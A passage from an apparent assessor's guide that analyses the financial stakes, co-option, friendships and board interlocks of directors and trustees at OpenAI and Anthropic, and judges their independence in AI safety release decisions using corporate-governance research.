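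Companies usually ask directors to fill in a yearly questionnaire about their outside interests. An assessor invited by the lab should request the completed forms, because they cover private holdings that outsiders can't find.

### Judging whether an interest is material

Delaware's courts judge whether a payment is material in light of the director's own finances, because the same sum can be trivial to one director and important to another. In *Orman v. Cullman* (2002), the Court of Chancery said that no fixed amount makes a consulting fee material. At an early stage of the case, the court found it reasonable to infer that a $75,000 fee was material to the director who received it.

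A simple ratio applies the same idea to a safety decision:

exposure = (value of the director's stake × expected fall in value) ÷ the director's total wealth

Suppose a director is worth $40 million, including $20 million of a lab's shares. If a delay would reduce the share price by 5%, the director would lose $1 million, or 2.5% of their wealth. A director worth $4 billion with the same stake would lose 0.025%. Anthropic's announcement that Reed Hastings had been appointed to its board mentioned his recent $50 million gift to Bowdoin College, so losing $1 million would probably matter little to him.

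The expected fall is the hardest number to estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so a 5% fall would erase $75 billion. According to Rijo's publication, PPC Land, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. Losing a month's revenue would cost less than 0.2% of the company's value. A delay of a few weeks would cause a 5% fall only if investors expected further trouble, such as customers moving permanently to a rival.

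That could happen, and financing contracts can make a delay more expensive. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, though the public version of the contract omits them. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss a target, it might lose funding as well as sales. An assessor should calculate the ratio for a small, a moderate and a severe fall, and ask the lab's finance staff which they expect.

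We can still compare directors without choosing a size for the fall, because the ratio is the fall multiplied by the share of the director's wealth invested in the lab. The director in the first example has half their wealth in the lab. If the fall were 5%, a founder with nearly all their wealth in the company would lose almost 5% of it, and nobody who owned shares without borrowing could lose more than 5%.

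Options can make the loss larger. When the share price is $83, exercising an option to buy at $75 would gain $8. If the price fell by 5%, to $78.85, that gain would shrink by 52%, to $3.85. An option with years left to run would lose a smaller part of its value, because the price might recover, but it would still usually fall by a larger percentage than the shares.

There is no established threshold above which the ratio becomes material. A reasonable starting point is to investigate any director whose loss would exceed 1% under the moderate estimate, and to treat a lower figure as reassuring only after checking the interests that the ratio omits. The 1% cutoff is a judgement, not a research finding.

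### Interests that the ratio misses

A director with no shares in a lab may still depend on it heavily through an employer. Suppose a director founded a software company and owns $500 million of its shares, and the company's next product needs a model the lab has not yet released. If a delay in the release reduced the company's value by 10%, the director would lose $50 million, fifty times the loss in the first example. The assessor should ask how much of the employer's business depends on the unreleased model and whether another lab's model could replace it.

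Partners in venture capital funds have a similar indirect interest, because they usually keep part of the fund's profits. Suppose a fund holds $5 billion of a lab's shares, its partners together keep 20% of any gain, and the director gets a tenth of that. If the investment is already well in profit, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the fund $250 million and the director $5 million. A director with $40 million would lose 12.5% of their wealth.

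Fees matter most to directors who are not rich. A director who receives $300,000 a year and expects to serve another five years would give up $1.5 million by losing the seat. That is under 4% of a $40 million fortune but half the wealth of an academic with $3 million. The academic may have no investment in the lab and could still lose that income by angering the people who control reappointment.

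Some ties push a director towards delay. A director with a large stake in a competing lab might gain if the lab they oversee released its model late. A vote for caution from someone who profits by it is weak evidence of independence, so the assessor should record whether each interest favours release or delay, as well as its size.

### How pay affects what directors do

Small payments can change directors' behaviour. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2008), in *Do Directors Perform for Pay?*, compared directors' attendance at board meetings with the fee they received for each one. American companies must name any director who attends fewer than 75% of meetings, so Adams and Ferreira could measure attendance across many boards over several years. Directors were less likely to fall below 75% where the fees were higher.

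The average fee was only about $1,000, a tiny part of a typical director's wealth, so an interest that is small relative to wealth may still have an effect. But attending a meeting is easy and uncontroversial, and the fee may have worked partly as a reminder that the company expected directors to attend. The result is therefore weak evidence that $1,000 could sway a vote on a dangerous model. Companies also choose their own fees, so those that pay more per meeting may differ in other ways that improve attendance.

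*Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk, Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer, provides stronger evidence that directors may share in benefits they are supposed to police. An option normally lets its holder buy shares at their price on the day of the grant, so it is worth more if that price is low. Some American companies exploited this by later picking a past date when the price was low and pretending that they had made the grant then. Bebchuk and colleagues examined grants from 1996 to 2005 and called a grant "lucky" if it fell on the day with the lowest share price of the month.

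The working paper *Lucky Directors* (2006) found that 9% of option grants to outside directors were "lucky", meaning they were made on the day of the month with the lowest stock price. Chance alone would produce roughly 5%, since a month has about 21 trading days. The paper estimated that about 1,400 outside directors at 460 companies had received opportunistically timed grants. Lucky grants to directors tended to coincide with lucky grants to executives, and lucky grants were more common at companies without a majority of independent directors on the board.

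Directors who received well-timed options had little reason to expose the chief executive for receiving the same. The pattern shows that directors who are independent on paper can take part in a scheme that benefits management. It doesn't prove that the options kept them quiet, since a weak board might allow well-timed grants to both directors and executives. The scheme became harder after 2002, when American law began to require companies to report grants within two business days.

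A fast-growing private lab can give directors a similar advantage by granting them shares or options shortly before a funding round raises the share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November, an increase of about 55% before allowing for newly issued shares. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI timed grants to favour directors. An assessor should still compare the date and price of every director's grant with the next funding round, and find out who decided on the grant.

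### Why owning shares can work against caution

Investors usually want directors to own shares, since owners have a reason to stop managers from wasting money. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it wrote that paying directors in shares helps align them with stockholders' financial interests, and that the main ways company law holds directors accountable all push them to put those interests first. Anthropic created the trust partly to counter that pressure in decisions that greatly affect people outside the company.

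Suppose delaying a model's release would certainly reduce the share price by 5%, while releasing it now would carry some chance of an accident that would reduce the price by 60%. A director who cared only about the shares would prefer to release the model if the chance of an accident were below about 8% (5 ÷ 60). If the accident would destroy the company, that director would still accept a chance of up to 5%, regardless of how many people the accident would harm.

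The result changes if a delay costs little. At a cost of 0.2%, close to a month of Anthropic's revenue, the director would release only if the chance of the 60% loss were below about 0.3%. Shareholding therefore does the most harm when a delay threatens the company's competitive position, which is also when management is likely to press hardest for release. Owning more shares doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the financial argument harder for the director to ignore.

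The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the closest large-scale test of whether boards that served shareholders well also kept risk under control. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos compared 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Companies with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, as did companies with more of their shares held by institutions such as pension funds.

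Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) also found, in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe*, that large banks whose boards scored as friendlier to shareholders performed significantly worse than other large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. These boards followed practices that investors generally recommend, and their banks were no less risky before the crisis.

One explanation is that shareholders wanted the risks. Erkens and colleagues found that companies with more institutional ownership took more risk before the crisis, and Beltratti and Stulz found that the banks that did best during the crisis had earned lower returns just before it. On this view, directors who listened to shareholders encouraged strategies that were profitable until the crisis. The losses don't show that anyone disregarded shareholders' interests, since a risk can look worthwhile in advance and still turn out badly.

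The poor share returns at companies with independent boards may reflect prudence by their directors. Erkens and colleagues found that these companies raised more new capital during the crisis, which made them safer for creditors but reduced the value of existing shares. A justified delay at an AI lab could also look like failure if share returns are the measure.

It is also possible that many outside directors didn't understand their banks' risks, or that the banks differed in ways that affected both their boards and their losses. Beltratti and Stulz found that reliance on short-term market funding helped explain which banks did badly, whatever their boards were like. The two studies can't separate all these causes. They give good reason not to treat loyalty to shareholders as evidence that a director will protect safety, but they don't show that independent directors made banks more dangerous.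 Caution about shareholding is probably more justified at an AI lab, because bank shareholders bore much of the loss themselves, while the victims of an AI accident may own no shares in the lab.

### OpenAI's directors

In September 2026, two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, listed commercial ties for six of the ten people then on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Their list appears in Not For Private Gain's review.

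| Director | Tie on the list | What an assessor still needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | Size of each stake, and how far each company depends on OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Stake in Sierra, and whether it could use other models |
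| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Stake in Quora, and Poe's reliance on new OpenAI models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Share of the fund's profits, and whether OpenAI is a tenant |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Value of the contract, and cost of a late model |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer | Same as for Vélez |

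OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the list. When it appointed Vélez and Vince in July, it presented their business careers as a strength. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Taylor thought the two bankers' background would be useful as OpenAI took on more business customers and users.

Of the six ties, the two to banks probably give a director the weakest reason to oppose delaying a release. A large bank can keep using its current model for another month, and its chief executive's wealth depends mostly on lending, fees and interest rates. Hackers often target banks, so Vélez and Vince may also have a professional reason to worry about a model with dangerous cyber abilities. An assessor should check the contracts, but should call either tie material to a release only if the contract is unusual.

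Sierra deserves more attention because its products depend on AI models. Investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025, and a founder's stake could easily be worth more than any board fee. Whether a delayed OpenAI release would hurt Sierra depends on how much it needs OpenAI's newest model. The same is true of Quora, though its Poe service also offers models from other labs, which should soften the effect of a delay.

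A delay to one model would hardly affect the data-centre fund, whose buildings operate for decades, but a lasting slowdown in AI development could. Ogunlesi's tie to the fund is therefore more relevant to a decision to stop training large models than to a decision to delay one by a few weeks.

Altman's investments are a separate issue because the other directors oversee him. The investments might give him a financial reason to favour certain deals or a faster schedule, but the board's independence depends on whether the other nine directors would resist. Five of those nine are on the list.

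Recusal can deal with a conflict over a single contract. For example, Taylor could leave the room while the board discusses terms for Sierra. Recusal works badly for safety decisions, because a major release affects all of OpenAI's customers at once. If all six directors on the list recused themselves from a decision by the company's board, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would remain.

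The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) looks less exposed. When OpenAI reconstituted it in September 2024, its members were Zico Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and the list of ties covers only one of them. The computer scientist Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. According to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, this met OpenAI's obligation to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation, and brought the Foundation's board to eleven members. He also joined the SSC, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

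An assessor should also check directors who are missing from the list. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the assessor should ask whether he still holds any equity from then. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model describes testing on Gray Swan's platform. A company that sells such tests may gain when labs do more of them, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with a customer. The assessor needs to know whether Kolter still has a stake in Gray Swan and how much OpenAI pays the company.

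The largest gap is information about directors' shareholdings. Before its 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity in it and that Altman's only interest was a small one through an investment fund. If that is still true, the ratio is zero for most of the board, which would be a strength. But OpenAI's agreement with California doesn't expressly forbid directors from holding shares, and the company is considering going public as early as 2027. OpenAI could easily say whether any director has received or been promised equity.

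### Anthropic's directors

The same questions apply to Anthropic, but critics seem to have examined its directors' outside business less closely than OpenAI's, so a shorter list of known ties is weak evidence that fewer exist. In October 2026 the board had six members and one vacant seat, according to loops.

| Director | Known position | What an assessor still needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
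| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Co-founders, chief executive and president | Share of their wealth in Anthropic |
| Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, a venture capital investor | Spark's remaining stake, and Razavi's share of the gain |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Anthropic shares, and other investments in AI |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft, director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Anthropic shares, and any energy deals between the two companies |
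| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Anthropic shares, and what Novartis buys from Anthropic |

The Amodeis are managers, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the board would resist management. As founders, they probably have most of their wealth in Anthropic, which would put their exposure close to the maximum.

Razavi has the clearest investor tie among the rest. Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership, lists Razavi under Spark Capital, which led the funding round Anthropic completed in 2023. Anthropic created a board seat for investors at that time and said it would give their perspectives direct representation. Nobody has hidden this interest, and an investor may well want to prevent an accident that would ruin the company. But when protecting outsiders from harm could lower the share price, an assessor shouldn't count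 Razavi as financially independent without first learning Spark's remaining stake and Razavi's share of its profits.

Narasimhan's position resembles those of Vélez and Vince. Novartis could benefit from AI that speeds up drug research, and when Anthropic announced his appointment, it said he shared its conviction about AI's promise in healthcare. That shared belief doesn't show that the companies have a contract. If Novartis buys Anthropic's products, the size of the purchases and the cost of waiting for a new model would determine whether the tie was material.

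Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* reports that Liddell has a board seat at Commonwealth Fusion. That seat calls for the same inquiry as Altman's investment in Helion, because both companies are trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion and AI labs need a lot of power. Altman's tie is stronger on the public facts, since the advocacy groups describe Helion as an OpenAI partner or supplier, while no public deal links Commonwealth Fusion to Anthropic.

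Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, left Anthropic's board in May. In a post, loops guesses that he left because of a conflict of interest. If so, his departure would be a mild sign that Anthropic takes such conflicts seriously.

Share ownership could matter more than any of these outside roles, and the assessor has better information about it here than at OpenAI. The prospectus must state how many shares each director owns, and the filed pay arrangements should show how much of the directors' fees comes in stock. At the IPO price, 100,000 shares would have been worth $8.3 million, and a 5% fall would cost their owner $415,000, or about 2% of the wealth of a director with $20 million. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior posts at very large companies, so the same holding would probably be a smaller part of their wealth.

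### The finances of the bodies above the boards

Anthropic's trustees would score zero on the ratio, because they hold no shares. The special stock that lets the trust elect directors also has no economic rights, so the trust would lose no money if a delay reduced Anthropic's value.

Not For Private Gain estimates that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth about $190 billion. A 5% fall in the stake's value would cost the Foundation about $9.5 billion that it could otherwise spend on medical research and other causes. The Foundation's directors wouldn't lose this money personally, and they owe their duties to its mission, but they could persuade themselves that a profitable release serves the mission by paying for more charity. An assessor should ask whether the Foundation's budget ever comes up when the board discusses safety.

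Anthropic's trustees could face a milder version of this conflict if their employers received grants from a fund that Anthropic plans to endow. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The others are the economist Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, into the fund, which will give to philanthropic organisations. The fund is separate from the trust, and no public evidence suggests that a trustee's employer will receive a grant. A rule excluding those employers from grants, or at least requiring disclosure, would resolve this concern.

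Stubbs also has a link to Anthropic through work at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs, as an AI adviser, helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. Stubbs gave up that advisory role before joining the trust but remains a professor and sits on the faculty's committee on AI. Since Harvard was the buyer, this link looks immaterial unless Anthropic also funds Stubbs's research.

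Future employment is a more serious concern. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic said that new trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a trustee with no stake when appointed can still later become an executive and receive a salary and shares. Nothing public suggests that the possibility of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. An assessor should still ask when the job discussions began, whether Cuéllar took part in trust decisions after that, and whether Anthropic requires a waiting period before a trustee or director can join its staff.

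## Checking interlocks, friendships and who chose the director

A director with no money at stake in a release may still hesitate to oppose a chief executive who is a friend or who arranged the director's seat. W.J. Rankin, for example, owed a debt of gratitude to the chief executive's family at Blue Bell. Researchers have looked for similar effects across many companies by checking who ran the company when each director joined, which directors share a past with the chief executive, and which boards are interlocked, meaning that one person serves on both.

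### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

Chief executives usually have some influence over who joins the board, even where independent directors make the formal choice. They can suggest names, meet the candidates and say whom they would find hard to work with. A director chosen this way may feel grateful to the chief executive or worry about losing the seat. Even a director who feels neither may side with the chief executive, because chief executives who can steer the choice tend to favour people who already agree with them about how fast the company should move.

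In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen proposed measuring this influence by co-option, the share of a board's directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. The average was roughly half in their sample of large American companies from 1996 to 2010.

Boards with more co-option supervised less strictly. Their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and were paid more without a matching increase in the link between pay and results. The companies also invested more, which Coles and colleagues interpreted as another sign of weak supervision, since managers often like to expand.

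The researchers then split the independent directors by when they had joined. Suppose eight of a board's ten directors are independent, but five of the eight joined under the current chief executive. The usual measure gives 80% independence. The stricter measure, which counts only independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office, gives 30%. The stricter measure better predicted how closely boards supervised management.

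For an AI lab, the finding about investment may matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. A board that approves such commitments too easily will find it harder to delay a model later, because the company will need the revenue. But higher investment isn't always excessive, and Coles and colleagues did not study decisions that affected the safety of people outside the company.

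Co-option also rises automatically with a chief executive's time in office, which makes the results harder to interpret. A very successful chief executive will keep the job for years and see most of the board replaced. The directors may then forgive a bad year because of the chief executive's record rather than out of loyalty. Coles and colleagues adjusted for time in office, but no adjustment can capture everything a board knows about its chief executive.

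Guo and Masulis's study of forced board changes suggests that joining after the chief executive doesn't by itself make a director compliant. Where a company had to add independent directors and kept its chief executive, co-option (the share of directors who joined after the chief executive) rose along with independence, but supervision still became stricter. Supervision also became stricter where independent directors took over nominations, so who chooses a director may matter more than when the director joined.

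### Co-option at OpenAI

Sam Altman's tenure could be counted from 2019, when he became OpenAI's chief executive, or from November 2023, when he returned to the job four days after the board dismissed him. The later date makes sense if the crisis changed his relationship with the board, because anyone who joined afterwards knew what had happened to the directors who opposed him.

| Director | Joined | Boards |
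| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Both |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Both |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Both |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince | July 2026 | Both |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Foundation only |

The table omits Altman because he rejoined the board in March 2024, and counting from that date would classify him as having co-opted himself.

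Counting from 2019, seven of the company's eight directors other than Altman (88%) joined under him, as did nine of ten on the OpenAI Foundation's board (90%). The exception on both boards is D'Angelo. Inside Philanthropy notes that he is the only member of the board that dismissed Altman who still has a seat.

Counting from November 2023 changes the result only for Taylor, who joined as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. If Taylor counts as joining with Altman rather than after him, co-option falls to 75% on the company's board and 80% on the Foundation's. Either way, co-option is well above the average Coles and colleagues found.

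They also proposed a version that weights each director by years of service, on the theory that influence grows with time. By December 2026 D'Angelo had served more than eight years and the company's other seven outside directors about 14 years between them, so weighted co-option on the company's board is only about 60%. It would rise to 100% if D'Angelo left.

All these figures use the date a director joined as a proxy for Altman's influence, and at OpenAI it is a poor one. After the crisis, Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a three-person board that did not include Altman. Both Altman's side and the departing directors had to accept the two new members. NTD reports that when Altman returned to the board, the new directors named alongside him were Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Fidji Simo, who has since left. So the three people who formally chose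 Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman included D'Angelo, who had taken part in dismissing Altman.

D'Angelo, however, joined in 2018, when Altman was already a director but not yet chief executive. If the test is whether Altman had a vote on the board when the director joined, D'Angelo counts as exposed to his influence, and Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman do not. The share is then five of eight on the company's board (63%) and seven of ten on the Foundation's (70%).

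Fortune (2026) goes further, stating that Altman selected the current board. That may fairly describe his informal influence, but the formal record doesn't establish it. Whether a chief executive has a board seat doesn't show who chose the directors, because chief executives can suggest every candidate without a seat or stay out of the search despite having one. OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing who first proposed each director and whether Altman interviewed the candidates or voted on them.

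### Who chose Anthropic's directors

Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so all of its outside directors joined under him and co-option among them is 100%. The same would be true of almost any company that a founder still runs, no matter who picked the directors. The figure is especially misleading at Anthropic because the Long-Term Benefit Trust selected most of its outside directors.

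For each director, the assessor should record who proposed them, who formally chose them and who could have blocked the choice. The assessor should also note who can replace the director, since that person may now have more influence than whoever made the original choice. The table shows this information for the October 2026 board. It uses the account by loops for elections before Anthropic went public and the company's prospectus for the situation afterwards.

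| Director | Chosen by | Who controls the seat since the IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | The co-founders' company |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred shares | The co-founders' company |
| Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | The trust, by inference | The trust |
| Vacant seat | Previously Jay Kreps, chosen by the trust | The trust |

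Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not name the trust, and loops inferred the trust's role by elimination. Anthropic's announcement that Narasimhan had joined supports this inference, because it said that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the seven-member board. Shareholders had elected the Amodeis and Razavi, so the other four, including Liddell, must have been the trust's choices.

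The trust chose three of the four outside directors and investors chose the fourth, Razavi, so none formally owes the seat to Amodei. If co-option is measured by who formally chose each director, it falls from 100% to zero among these four. But the co-founders' company now holds most of the votes for seats that the trust doesn't fill, so if Razavi stays, re-election will depend on the chief executive and his fellow founders, and no longer on investors alone.

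Zero is too generous in any case, because somebody also had to choose the trustees. Anthropic's executives picked the first five, of whom only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee in October. The trustees now choose new members, but they do so in consultation with the company, according to its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic, 2026). Consultation can mean anything from a courtesy call to an effective veto. Daniela Amodei publicly praised Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs and Narasimhan when they were appointed, which is normal for a company's president and shows only that she didn't object in public.

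Amodei's influence over the trust's directors is therefore indirect. Executives chose the first trustees, those trustees helped to choose later ones, and the trustees choose directors. Each step weakens any personal obligation to him but does less to remove a shared outlook, since people tend to pick successors who think as they do. The assessor should ask the trustees which names they considered for each board seat, and whether they ever appointed someone management opposed or dropped someone after management objected.

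The trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its IPO documents may help show who chose a director. In October, loops pointed out that a separate, then-unpublished voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. An assessor should check whether it does, and whether it still applied after the IPO. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, trustees might avoid candidates the founders would oppose, even if nobody ever used the power.

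Leaving a seat empty also affects who controls the board. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, so the trust had appointed only three of the six directors. If those three had voted against the other three, the vote would have been tied. According to loops, the chief executive could break ties as long as he had no conflict of interest. The trust therefore lacked a majority, even though it had the right to elect one. The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as a slow search, but an assessor should record how long each vacancy lasts and who benefits from it.

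### Friends and former colleagues

A director who is friends with the chief executive may find it unpleasant to accuse them of recklessness, and may too readily believe their account of a test result. Stock exchange rules don't cover friendship, so researchers have had to find their own ways to detect it.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies from 1996 to 2005. They checked whether each director and the chief executive had both served in the military, attended the same university, come from the same region, studied the same subject, worked in the same industry, or were linked through a third person. They classed directors with at least two of these ties as socially dependent.

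By the conventional test, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were once Hwang and Kim also excluded socially dependent directors. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

A shared background is only a rough sign of friendship. Two people can attend the same university 20 years apart and never meet, and close friends may share nothing on the list. The industry criterion would be nearly useless at an AI lab, where many qualified directors have worked in technology. If it counted, one more coincidence would be enough to classify these directors as dependent.

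Some of these ties can mean very little, as an example from Anthropic shows. Stubbs is a professor at Harvard, and Narasimhan sits on the board of fellows at Harvard Medical School. A computer search would link the two, and Stubbs can now help decide whether Narasimhan keeps his seat. But Harvard employs thousands of people, and Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board months before Stubbs joined the trust. Unless they have worked together, a reviewer need only note the link.

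In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate tried to get better evidence on whether directors' links to chief executives cause weaker supervision. They studied about 1,500 large American companies, recording links that directors and chief executives had formed elsewhere through earlier jobs, education, and organisations such as clubs and charities. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors with whom they had such links. Simply comparing companies with and without these links is therefore unreliable, because a powerful chief executive may also weaken supervision in other ways.

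Fracassi and Tate therefore used the deaths and retirements of directors, which change a board for reasons that usually have little to do with the chief executive's plans. If four of ten outside directors have links to the chief executive and one of the four dies, the linked share falls from 40% to 33% (three of nine). If one of the other six dies instead, it rises to 44% (four of nine). Comparing companies in these two situations gives a better idea of the effect of the links themselves.

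They found that directors' links to the chief executive reduced the company's value, particularly where little else constrained management. Companies with more of these links also made more acquisitions that destroyed value. Directors' deaths provide a stronger test than retirements, because an unhappy director may retire early. The evidence concerns shareholders' money, but a poor acquisition resembles a premature release in that management wants to go ahead and the directors must be willing to oppose it.

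Friendship with the chief executive can also help directors oversee safety. James Westphal surveyed chief executives and outside directors for *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999) and found that social ties could increase directors' involvement by making chief executives more willing to ask them for advice. Adams and Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive might keep bad news from a strict board because the directors can use what they learn against him. A friend might therefore be the first director to hear about a worrying test. This protects the public only if the friend acts on the information or passes it on, so the assessor should ask for an example of a director doing so.

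Disclosing a director's friendship with the chief executive may make the director less independent, even though publicity gives the director a reason to appear fair. Jacob Rose and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure with experienced directors in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?* (2014). The directors considered a case in which cutting research spending would raise profits enough to earn the chief executive a bonus. Those told to imagine a friendship with the chief executive were more willing to make the cut, and they cut even more when the case also said that the company had disclosed the friendship.

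One explanation is that disclosing a friendship eases a director's conscience, so the director feels freer to act on it. The directors were responding to a hypothetical friend, and nobody's career or reputation was at stake, so the size of the effect in a real boardroom is uncertain. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat disclosure as a remedy. Labs should tell an assessor about friendships, but also keep the chief executive's close friends off the committee that reviews releases.

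A useful record for a lab would list how each director met the chief executive, the years they worked together, any joint investments, and whether they see each other outside work. It should cover other senior managers too, since the head of research may want a release more than the chief executive does. Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he has worked with Altman and probably with many of the staff whose work he now reviews.

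Christiano has also openly criticized the company. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes his warning that advanced AI could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, "is currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Having said this publicly, he would find it embarrassing to stay silent as a director. The statement is stronger evidence that he would object than his former employment is that he wouldn't, though criticizing an industry in public is easier than voting against a former colleague.

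### Reciprocal interlocks and wider networks

An interlock is reciprocal when an executive of each company sits on the other's board. Each executive then helps supervise the other, so both have a reason to be lenient. The exchange rules cover only the case where one of the lab's executives sits on the pay committee of the company that employs the director.

Kevin Hallock's *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation* (1997) measured how common reciprocal interlocks were and how they related to executive pay. It examined 9,804 board seats at the largest American companies, using data from the early 1990s. About 8% of chief executives were in a reciprocal interlock with another chief executive. Under a wider definition, about 20% of companies were interlocked with another company, meaning that a current or retired employee of each sat on the other's board.

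Chief executives with reciprocal interlocks earned much more than others, but mainly because they ran larger companies, and most of the gap disappeared when Hallock adjusted for the characteristics of the company and the chief executive. Some companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to exchange directors. When Hallock excluded interlocks between companies with a documented business relationship, the remaining ones were associated with pay up to 17% higher. The effect appeared to be larger in the 1970s.

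This is a correlation, and it concerns pay, which a director can raise with almost no personal sacrifice. Delaying a rival's product or a friend's favorite project takes more courage, so a reciprocal interlock might have a weaker or stronger effect on those decisions. An assessor can check for one at a lab by comparing every outside board its executives sit on with its directors' employers. Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and is Sierra's chief executive, which links the two companies in one direction. The interlock would become reciprocal if an OpenAI executive joined Sierra's board.

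Evidence from China seems at first to contradict this. In *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024) found that directors who were more central in the network created by interlocks were more likely to dissent. A director is more central if shared board service connects them to more of the other directors, directly or through intermediaries. For example, someone on three boards with nine other members each has up to 27 direct colleagues, while someone on one such board has nine.

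They argue that a central director can learn things that management hasn't reported, and has more to gain from a public reputation for vigilance. They examined these explanations by looking at how the effect varied with a company's transparency and with how often the media mentioned the director. The effect was weaker for independent directors, which limits the finding's value here. In China, a large shareholder may have put a non-independent outside director on the board, and that shareholder's support could make dissent less risky for the director. An independent director with an equally wide network may lack such support.

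Companies might also invite people onto several boards because they are knowledgeable and confident, and those qualities could lead central directors to dissent regardless of their position in the network. Dissent is also so rare in China that a large relative increase could still be small in practice. If centrality doubled the 0.27% rate that Ding and colleagues found, a director's board would still see only about one dissent in 185 proposals.

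The American and Chinese findings are consistent once we separate directors' links to management from their links to people outside the company. A friendship or reciprocal interlock with the chief executive makes it harder to object, because objecting could damage a relationship the director values. Outside links make the director less dependent on management for information and give them a reputation to protect elsewhere. An assessor therefore has to count the two kinds of link separately, because the total is a poor measure of independence.

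According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including time as chief risk officer, and belongs to several business groups, such as the Business Roundtable. He could learn through these connections how other large companies control dangerous technology, and they give him a standing that doesn't depend on Altman. They would help him less in judging whether a model can hide its abilities. Christiano's contacts among safety researchers and government evaluators are better suited to that.

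A wide network can also discourage objections if its members disapprove of them. James Westphal and Poonam Khanna found in *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003) that when directors had helped reduce a chief executive's power at one company, fellow directors elsewhere consulted them less and left them out of informal conversations. This treatment made them less likely to take part in such changes again. So reputation encourages a director to object only if the people whose opinions matter to that director respect objections. The assessor might ask each director whose respect they would lose by blocking a release, and whose they would lose by allowing it.

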